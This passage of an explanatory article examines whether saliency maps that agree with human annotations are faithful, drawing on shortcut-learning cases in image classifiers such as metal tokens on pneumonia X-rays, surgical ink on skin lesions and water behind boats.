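where S_PASTA is the predicted rating, S_class is the class score, and λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE. At λ = 1 only approval counts, and the paper warns that such a method would neglect what the model does. In one of its two illustrated examples, going from 0 to 1 raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. In the other, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed, from 0.069 to 0.067. Two images cannot establish how often this happens, but they do show that a map can become more pleasing while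 becoming much less faithful.

The paper also reports that choosing the map with the highest predicted rating for each image gave an average faithfulness of 0.063, against 0.058 for all methods together. The researchers conclude that maps people approve of need not be less faithful. But both figures are on a correlation scale and close to zero, so there was little faithfulness to lose. Still, PASTA is meant to work alongside measures of faithfulness, and ratings are the right kind of evidence for deciding which of several equally faithful maps people will understand.

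### Using agreement to judge the model

Bang and colleagues instead use the Pointing Game and IoU to measure a property of the model. They average the scores over a dataset and report the result next to accuracy. This helps someone who doesn't know what shortcut to look for, because annotators only need to mark the acceptable evidence, and reliance on anything outside it should lower the score.

One experiment used photographs of faces and networks that predict whether a person is smiling. One network was trained on photographs in which black hair nearly always went with a smile and blond hair with no smile. It was 93.6% accurate on similar photographs and 66.2% accurate on balanced ones, and its map never peaked in the mouth. A network trained on balanced photographs was 92.4% accurate on the balanced test, but its maps peaked in the mouth only 26.3% of the time. Cheeks and eyes also show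 a smile, so scoring maps against a mask of the mouth alone penalizes a network that may be using good evidence.

Three further networks were trained on the balanced photographs, and each was 92–93% accurate. Their maps peaked in the mouth for 84%, 0.2% and 39% of images. The network with 0.2% concentrated on the nose. That is a fault only if the nose is not acceptable evidence of a smile, which no measurement of the network can determine.

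Using the scores this way also requires faithful maps. Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, Bang and colleagues found average IoU scores between 0 and 0.2 with gradient maps. With Grad-CAM, which they ran on the 150 classifiers with convolutional layers, the scores were between 0.1 and 0.6. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and they recommend using one method for every model in a comparison. They also argue that averaging over many decisions makes up for occasional faulty maps. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove the bias of a method that favours edges or the centre in every image.

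A shortcut can also lie inside the mask. In an example from the paper, a network might recognise apples by their redness because every apple in its training photographs was red. Its maps would fall on the apple and score well, but the network would fail on green apples.

### When agreement is a fair proxy

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods that may be used widely or in critical settings. One of its arguments, based on cause and effect, is that once someone has the map, comparing it with a mask adds information about the annotators but not about how the model works.

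The critique also warns about plausible maps that accompany wrong predictions, which it calls misleading explanations. Choosing methods for their plausibility makes these more likely, because the maps will look sensible whether or not the model is right. The critique instead proposes developing methods whose maps look plausible when the decision is good and implausible when it is bad, so that an odd map works as a warning, as the map of the copyright tag did.

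The argument about cause and effect is correct for someone who knows nothing else about the model. But if experiments have already shown that a classifier relies on the horse, a map that highlights the sky must be wrong, and comparing the map with a mask of the horse will reveal the error. Agreement is a fair proxy for faithfulness when there is independent evidence that, for the images being scored, the model relies on what is inside the mask and on little else.

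Accuracy alone does not show that a model follows the intended reasoning, although benchmarks often treat it as if it did. The German research centre DFKI, in an online catalogue of evaluation measures, identifies this as the central assumption behind comparing explanations with annotations. The assumption was false for the Fisher vector classifier, even though its average precision on horses was 80%. DFKI also passes on advice to score only predictions that are correct and confident. This removes images in which the model missed the object, but it would keep many of the tagged horses, which the classifier got right because of the tag. Better evidence comes from interventions on the model, or from test images designed to control which cues predict the label.

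A correct map can also fail because the mask was drawn for a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". A correct map for the second question could leave out most of the dog, since both breeds have four legs and a tail, and it would then have a poor IoU with a mask that outlines the whole animal.

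Researchers can measure how closely the condition holds for a given classifier. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to select the regions that make a photograph "diagonal", "symmetric" and so on, then blurred those regions and ran a composition classifier again. Its class score fell by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.16 when they blurred random regions of the same area, so people and the classifier relied on much of the same evidence.

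However, the match was too loose to use for ranking other masks, because regions that agreed better with the experts could affect the classifier less. Regions chosen by computer to fit the experts' selections as closely as possible overlapped them by 0.67, on a measure similar to IoU, and blurring these regions lowered the class score by 0.55. Regions chosen from a general template for each label overlapped the selections by only 0.41, but blurring them lowered the score by 0.71. The larger drop may be partly due to size, since the template regions extended much further beyond the experts' selections.

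## What did classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions rely on?

Medical images often contain things that are not part of the patient, such as letters marking left and right, rulers and surgical ink. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups reported that classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions responded to such things. Those classifiers are now out of date, and newer models have to be tested separately, but some of the designs are still in use. DenseNet-121, the network in both of the main X-ray studies, was also one of the two networks in the 2026 study of Grad-CAM at a new hospital.

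The evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others, and it is weakest for the often-repeated claim that skin lesion classifiers relied on rulers.

### Pneumonia and the metal token

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They kept 3,807 X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, as an outside test. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

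They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
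| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jump to 0.931 came from comparisons between the hospitals rather than from more data. When the researchers tested the same network on each hospital's images separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

Knowing only the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia in such a mixture. Based on the overall rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would correctly order about 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74 of the pairs of one pneumonia image and one other image. In another quarter of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital. These are ties and count half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861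 for this rule.

The high combined figure is not conclusive by itself. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the mixture, even though training on one hospital's images could not have rewarded it for telling the hospitals apart. The two sets of patients may have looked different in ways that any pneumonia detector would pick up.

A second experiment deals with this better. The researchers put together training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital.

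| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the networks did on test images from those hospitals. This was true whichever hospital had more pneumonia, but the networks did not improve on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the improvement at the training hospitals, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals for its results overlap.

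The metal token enters through a separate network, which the researchers trained to name the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. To see where the information was, they divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and calculated, for every cell,

P(NIH) = e^(Y_NIH) / ( e^(Y_NIH) + e^(Y_MSH) + e^(Y_IU) )

where each Y is that cell's score for one of the three hospital systems. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% probability. The evidence was almost everywhere, so a plain map would have lit up most of the image. The researchers therefore subtracted the average from each map to leave only the strongest regions. What remained in their examples was a corner with a metal token, which technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right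 side.

The well-known saliency maps that highlight the token explain the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues showed that the token reveals which hospital an X-ray came from and that pneumonia networks exploit that information, but also that a network can recognise the hospital without the token. They did not report removing the token from an X-ray and running the pneumonia network again.

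A radiologist's outline of pneumonia covers part of the lungs. If the pneumonia network had relied on the token alone, a correct map would have scored 0 against that outline, both on the Pointing Game and on the share of relevance inside the outline. If the network identified the hospital from faint differences all over the picture, a correct map would be spread out too, and its share of relevance inside the outline would be close to that of a uniform map. An auditor would probably see a blurry map and conclude that the attribution method had failed.

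### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers training COVID-19 detectors often took infected patients' X-rays from one collection and everyone else's from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers and researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH archive of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

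The detector did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. The researchers then trained a second detector on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from one region. It also did well on held-out images from its own dataset and poorly on the other dataset.

Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. Many patients in Spain had a positive laboratory test but may have had no visible signs in the lungs, which would make the outside test harder. But the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

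The maps were made with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays of uninfected patients, instead of using one black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted the letters that label left and right, and others highlighted arrows that authors had drawn on their published figures. Maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. In one infected patient's X-ray, the bottom corners were highlighted most strongly, and in another, only the diaphragm was highlighted.

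Compared with a mask of diseased lung, the maps that marked the corners and the diaphragm would score at or near zero, and a map that marked both the lungs and a letter would get a middling score. When the label came from a laboratory test and the lungs look normal, a radiologist has nothing to outline, so a human-agreement benchmark can't score the map.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the letter markers directly by swapping them between one X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected one, so the odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, none of these lowered the infected patient's score more than the marker did, and only four raised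 the uninfected patient's score more.

This is a stronger test than the edits of the horse photograph, because any traces of cutting and pasting should have affected the results with the random patches too. But it covers only one pair of images, so it cannot show how often a marker determined the classifier's answer.

The shoulders also mattered. In the positive images, they tended to be at the upper edge. When the researchers moved an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57 and the map highlighted the shoulders. Four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. Shoulders are harder for an auditor to recognize as a shortcut than letters are, because they are part of the anatomy and a map that highlights them may not look especially odd to a layperson.

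The researchers also examined the detectors without saliency maps, by training two networks to turn an uninfected patient's X-ray into a convincing image of an infected patient, and the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. The detectors reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. This confirms that the changes included what the detectors used, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

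### The ruler story

In the usual Clever Hans story about skin cancer, a network matched dermatologists at recognising the disease, but its saliency maps showed that it was mostly detecting rulers. *AI and the ruler* (Alex, 2023), a post on the blog Weird Universe, quotes a retelling that calls the ruler the "single most influential thing" the model looked for. The magazine Physics World likewise reported that a network for skin lesions "was discovered to actually be looking for" a ruler.

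The post traces the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short comment on two letters in a dermatology journal. Three of its five authors had worked on the Stanford system that *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) presented. The comment warns about unstandardised photographs and gives the example that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". It adds that images with rulers were more often malignant in the training data.

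The passage gives no other evidence. It does not report the number of images with rulers or the error rates with and without them, and it does not mention a saliency map or a test in which someone removed a ruler. Narla and colleagues described a tendency they had noticed. Later writers presented it as the main thing the network had learned and added saliency maps to the account.

Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who worked on both papers, gave a similar account to the Daily Beast and explained that dermatologists usually get out a ruler only when a lesion worries them. This is a plausible reason why a network might learn to use rulers, but it doesn't show how much this one relied on them.

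### Surgical ink and scale bars

Surgeons often mark suspicious skin with a violet pen before operating. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) before and after applying the ink. They also cropped the photographs of the marked lesions to little more than the lesion itself.

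| Images of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly called benign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink pushed more of the 107 moles over the threshold for melanoma, raising the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The AUC fell much less because the ink also raised the scores of melanomas, so the network could still rank the lesions fairly well.

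Digital editing cannot explain the result, because the ink was real and the lesion was the same. Cropping isolates the ink's effect less well. It left only 3 false alarms, far fewer than in the photographs that never had ink, so it must have done more than remove the ink's effect. It may have removed other misleading surroundings or given the network a larger view of the lesion.

The researchers also made plain gradient maps, which linked the blue markings to the false alarms. Those maps would have scored poorly against a mask of the mole, since the ink was on the skin around it. In this case, the comparison of the photographs independently supports the maps.

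Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the ruler story in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, under the same trial registration. They used a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images and another set of photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They made six copies of each image, each with a different manufacturer's scale bar, for a total of 910 images including the originals.

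Without a bar, the network correctly called 87.9% of the moles benign. Four of the six bars cut this figure to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network called all 107 moles melanomas. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, from 0.953 to as little as 0.520, hardly better than guessing. No bar significantly changed the share of melanomas detected.

Two of the bars did not significantly affect the network's output for the moles, so it is too broad to say that the network relies on scale bars. It responded to some aspect of the appearance of particular bars, such as their thickness, colour or position, but the comparison does not identify which. The test used no saliency maps.

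### Coloured patches on harmless moles

A shortcut can also make a malignant lesion look benign to a classifier. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used 21,804 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a large public source of skin photographs. In these images, a coloured calibration patch appeared next to 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones.

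The researchers trained VGG16, a standard network, on these images. It correctly classified 99.9% of the benign lesions with patches, but only 53.7% of those without. The combined figure of 75.0% hid this difference. An average agreement score can hide the horse photographs with tags in the same way.

Nauta and colleagues ran two tests of how much the network relied on the patches. They first removed the patches from benign images by inpainting, which uses another network to fill the gaps, here with pixels that look like skin. The predicted probability of cancer rose for 99.7% of the images, and the share correctly classified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%.

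Then they pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, leaving out images in which the patch would have covered part of the lesion. The share of cancers the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling in the same areas with artificial skin did not cause a similar drop, so the patch caused the drop, not what it covered.

The result from pasting patches is harder to interpret than the result from removing them. After the researchers painted over the patches in the training images and retrained the network, removing patches from the test images only lowered the share correctly called benign from 99.9% to 99.3%. But pasting patches next to cancers still reduced detection from 83.9% to 51.2%. The retrained network had seen no patches in its skin training images, so it could hardly have learned from those images that patches meant "benign". Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches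 made its predictions unreliable because they were so unfamiliar.

The same doubt applies to the scale bars and the ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* suggests that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, but the experiment did not test this. An added object can change an answer because the network learned to associate it with a disease, or because the network handles unfamiliar objects badly. In both cases the output depends on the object, so a faithful map should mark it. The cause matters when fixing the network, because removing a misleading correlation from the training data will not help much if the object never appeared in that data.

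Nauta and colleagues made no saliency maps. They count it as an advantage that their method gives figures for a whole dataset without anyone inspecting maps one by one. But someone has to know about the patches first and be able to cut them out. If a classifier's answer depended mainly on a patch, a scale bar or a ruler, a faithful map of that answer would score poorly against an outline of the lesion.

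Their work also offers a little evidence about rulers. As a check on the inpainting, they filled in random parts of images that had no patches. In a few cases this covered ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped. Ruler markings are more common beside malignant lesions in the ISIC images too. These cases are interventions, but a handful of accidental ones in another network can't confirm the Stanford remark.

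### Why these cues predict disease

Most of these cues come from the way doctors work. Patients too ill to go to the radiology department get X-rays at the bedside from a portable machine. Most of the Mount Sinai images were taken this way, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The type of machine therefore gives some indication of how ill a patient is, even without examining the lungs.

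The same thing happens inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found that a network could correctly identify the department for all 6,254 test images. When they inspected the images by hand, they saw that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text.

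Some cues are consequences of the diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many X-rays labelled with this condition in the NIH collection already show the tube. A network that detects tubes would do well on that collection but could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Part of the large difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals may come from the labelling. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used.

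A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can be a warning that a model uses a shortcut, but steady accuracy doesn't rule one out, because many hospitals follow similar routines and the same shortcut can work in all of them. Zech and colleagues note that a network relying on signs of a portable scanner might do well elsewhere and still be of little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones, so either could support a shortcut that an outside test would miss.

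The direction of the X-ray beam seems to have misled some pneumonia classifiers. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a training procedure that discourages a network from using it. The resulting classifier did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one, which is indirect evidence that the ordinary classifier had used the beam direction and performed worse because of it.

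### Later work on models and datasets

Later studies have looked for shortcuts in whole datasets as well as in single classifiers. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts, including text and patient positioning, are a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. The paper also says that adding more data does not necessarily help. Its pipeline automatically checks large collections and selects images for people to examine, which might have caught the inverted files at Mount Sinai sooner.

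A Dartmouth study of knee X-rays shows how much a network can learn from the circumstances of a scan. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, reports that their models could "predict" whether people drank beer. According to Ocean State Media, the models also often predicted who ate beans, and they drew on race, gender and the city of the scan. The network could also identify the model of the X-ray machine.

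No specialist could draw a mask for this task, because no part of a knee shows whether the patient drinks beer. One of the researchers told Ocean State Media that people assume such an association comes from the patient's physiology. A saliency map that happened to highlight the joint could easily encourage that mistake.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests COVID-19 datasets with networks that each respond to one type of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate the infected patients' images from the others, with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

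One of those three was BIMCV, a Spanish collection that also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second detector. The findings need not conflict, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and combining the two could have introduced differences that BIMCV alone does not have. A detective also detects only the type of cue it was trained for, so finding no shortcut in sharpness or contrast does not rule out markers or positioning.

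Sharpness and contrast are hard to show on a saliency map because they have no specific location in the image. A network that relied on contrast might respond most strongly where the dark lungs meet the ribs and heart. A faithful map would then highlight the lungs and could score well against a radiologist's mask.

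## When is reliance on the background a shortcut?

Using a copyright tag to recognize a horse or a metal token to detect pneumonia is a shortcut, because neither is evidence of the label. Backgrounds are harder to judge because they can be evidence. Most boats in photographs are on water, so someone who sees a blurry white shape on a lake can reasonably guess that it is a boat.

### Boats without water

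The Fisher vector model that used the copyright tag did nearly as well as the neural network on boats, with an average precision of 70.9% against 77.2%. In the conference version of *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues found that the Fisher vector model's maps mostly marked the water below the boats, while the network's maps mostly marked the boats. Maps averaged over many boat photographs showed the same pattern.

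Lapuschkin and colleagues' 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors includes Fisher vector maps of photographs in which sailing boats received negative relevance because they covered some of the water. According to these maps, the boats counted as evidence against "boat". A person standing in front of the water also received strong negative relevance, although people and boats often appear together in this collection.

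The researchers also gave both models a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector map showed strong evidence against "boat", and the model labelled the wreck an aeroplane. The sky may explain that label, since the model relied on sky in the upper part of the image to recognise aeroplanes. The network's map still showed evidence for "boat" along the outline of the wreck.

This is weaker evidence than the edits of the copyright tag, because it concerns only one photograph and a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in more than its surroundings. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues expected the Fisher vector model to do much worse on boats out of water, but testing this properly would require many photographs of boats in dry docks and on trailers.

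Even if the model relies on water to recognise boats, this isn't obviously a fault. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues thought it made perfect sense for the same model to use rail tracks to recognise trains and tableware to recognise dining tables, and they wrote that the context may be "the informative part". It is hard to see why rails under a train should be acceptable evidence if water under a boat is not.

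### Swapping the background

The usual way to measure reliance on backgrounds is to keep the object and change what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference between them indicates how much the model uses the background's information about the class. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave these results:

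| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Objects on backgrounds from the same class | 82.3% |
| Objects on backgrounds from random classes | 76.3% |

The right background adds 6 points when we compare the last two rows, which is fairer than comparing the first and last rows, where the difference is 20. The difference between the last two rows was 6–14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained on only the nine classes.

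Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. That figure is a worst case, because they searched for backgrounds that would cause this error.

They also concluded that networks require the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted an image if the network recognised the original but failed when the object was on a random background. "Require" seems too strong, because a random background can mislead the network as well as remove useful information, and pasting the object can also cause errors.

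Training a network on images with random backgrounds made it 17.3 points more accurate on such images but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of the loss may come from training on pasted images, but one would also expect a loss if ordinary backgrounds contain useful evidence.

Newer models still depend on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds from increasingly different classes. Accuracy was 9–19 points lower on backgrounds from the least similar classes than on those from the most similar. From the background alone, six representative models identified a missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

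"Similar" here means similar according to the weights of image classifiers. The steady decline did not appear when Bersch and colleagues measured similarity with WordNet, a database of word meanings. With some backgrounds, more often scenes of human environments, accuracy instead rose as the classes became less similar.

Swapping one background for another of the same type also affects a model's output. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports paired swaps for birds in vision-language models, which relate images to text. Changing the type of background, from land to water or the reverse, shifted the models' preference for their original answer 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as a swap within the same type. Without the same-type swap as a control, a test would exaggerate the effect of background type.

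Averages also hide large differences between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, and the classifiers chose among the eight objects. The table gives the average change in accuracy for 20 classifiers, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey:

| Object | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
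|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

The classifiers recognised aeroplanes no better against clouds than against grey, but much worse against buildings. The background barely affected how well they recognised dogs. One reason may be that ImageNet has more than 100 dog classes and this test adds up their probabilities, so a classifier that confuses one breed with another still gets the answer right.

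The combinations that were hard for some classifiers were also hard for others. Li used half of the classifiers to choose the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, then tested it on the other half with new photographs. Pasting alone barely affected 14 of the classifiers in the second half. Their accuracy fell from 50.3% with random assignments to 43.7% with the hardest one. Most of the drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

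### Removing one patch at a time

Pasting always leaves some doubt about whether the edit itself affected the result. Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token. An experimenter can leave out a token without filling the gap with grey or invented pixels.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this for each of the 196 patches in an image. The influence of patch k is

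Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_(−k)

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class and ŷ_(−k) is its confidence without that patch. They then compared patches outside the box around the object with patches inside it. One index divides the average influence outside by the average inside, like the outside-inside ratio but with measured changes in the output instead of map scores. The other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside:

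M = max(Δ_k outside the box) / max(Δ_k inside the box)

A value above 1 means that the single most influential patch is outside the box. The researchers tested three transformers with the same architecture. One had learned from labelled images. The other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned from images without labels. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average M was 0.64 for the first model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, so training made a difference even with the same architecture. The same three classes had the highest averages for every model:

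| Class | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

Geysers, rapeseed, basketballs and volleyballs also appeared on the lists of high-scoring classes. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred images and named several causes. Pucks and balls can be as small as one patch, and the models used the players, uniforms or helmets instead. Some rapeseed boxes contain a few plants and others a whole field. Photographs of space bars look nearly identical to those in the class "typewriter keyboard". In some images, the most influential patches covered a watermark.

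Not all of these are shortcuts. A space bar on its own is a plain strip, and people recognise it by the keyboard around it. A watermark has no such connection to the object, but the index treats the watermark and the keyboard the same. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure reliance on anything outside the annotated region, which is only a proxy for reliance on spurious features.

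The index also has a technical weakness. A small box leaves more patches outside it, so the largest influence among those patches will tend to be higher by chance alone. This could partly explain why the model trained with labels averaged 0.88 for the smallest boxes and 0.51 for the largest.

The other weakness, which matters more for boats, is that removing one patch of water leaves the rest in place. The model's confidence may therefore hardly change even if the model depends heavily on water. This makes the method better suited to finding a watermark than a broad background.

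### What makes a correlation spurious?

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Raising the tide would not brighten the night, but each still helps predict the other. Similarly, adding water to a scene would not create a boat, but water is still good evidence that a boat is nearby. A standard that accepts only causal cues would therefore reject a cue that may work well almost everywhere.

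Few researchers use that standard. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal account of spuriousness in 4% of them. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it would not hold for new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was not something a person would use (18%). A paper could give more than one of these reasons.

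Whether a correlation will hold for new data depends on which data. No cue works in every possible collection of images, so someone has to specify where the model will be used. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, express this as a formula for predicting the errors of vision-language models. For a single cue, it is

predicted error = E + R × d

where E is the error when the cue does not mislead, R is the extra error when it does, and d is the share of cases in which it misleads. To measure R for scene context, they erased an object, left its usual companions in place and asked the model whether the object was there. They subtracted the error on a question about an unrelated absent object, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" would not count as reliance on the scene.

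Suppose one boat detector has E = 5% and R = 40 points because it relies on water, and another has E = 10% and R = 5 points. In a harbour where water misleads in 2% of cases, their predicted errors are 5.8% and 10.1%, so the detector that relies on water is better. In a boatyard where water misleads in 80% of cases, the predicted errors are 37% and 14%, so the other is much better.

These numbers are invented, but this way of choosing has been tested on real models. In tests where most questions were misleading, the chosen model's error on two image collections was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by E alone. The predicted improvement did not appear on a third collection.

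*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines spuriousness by the purpose of the task. People first decide which features are relevant to the task as intended, and any correlation between the label and another feature is then spurious. In the survey's example, a model sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is spurious if the model is meant to judge the bird by its body, but if it is meant to judge the bird by its habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious.

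The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. The link between horses and the copyright tag came from the choice of photographs, so it would probably disappear in a newly collected dataset. The link between boats and water would probably remain, because boats are found on water. Water is therefore a safer cue than the tag, but it can still be a shortcut if the task is to recognise a boat wherever it is.

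*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of misleading backgrounds, uses a narrower test. It notes that people also use context, and considers a background cue harmful if the cue is enough to make the model predict the class when the object is absent. The boat classifier would fail this test if it labeled a photograph of empty sea "boat". A model that uses water only to settle doubtful cases could pass.

The model's purpose seems the most useful of these standards, because it also determines where the model has to work and which mistakes matter. By this standard, the Fisher vector model's use of water is a shortcut in a general boat detector but may be acceptable in a program that sorts pictures of harbours. Its saliency map would be equally faithful in both cases.

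### One map, two masks

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, of which a boat covers 2,000 and water covers 3,000. One classifier relies mainly on the water, and its correct map puts 85% of the relevance there and 10% on the boat. Another relies mainly on the boat, and its correct map puts 80% on the boat and 12% on the water. The share of relevance inside the mask depends on what the annotators included:

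| Map | Mask of the boat | Mask of the boat and water |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on the water | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Mostly on the boat | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The map that highlights the water scores worse than a uniform map if only the boat counts as the correct region, but it scores best if the boat's usual setting counts too.

Benchmarks often make this choice without discussing it. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) compared attribution methods on 11,849 ImageNet photographs by how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the object's box. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) chose box-based measures in the belief that boxes clearly separate the features likely to be relevant from the irrelevant ones. For images of boats, this assumes that water is irrelevant.

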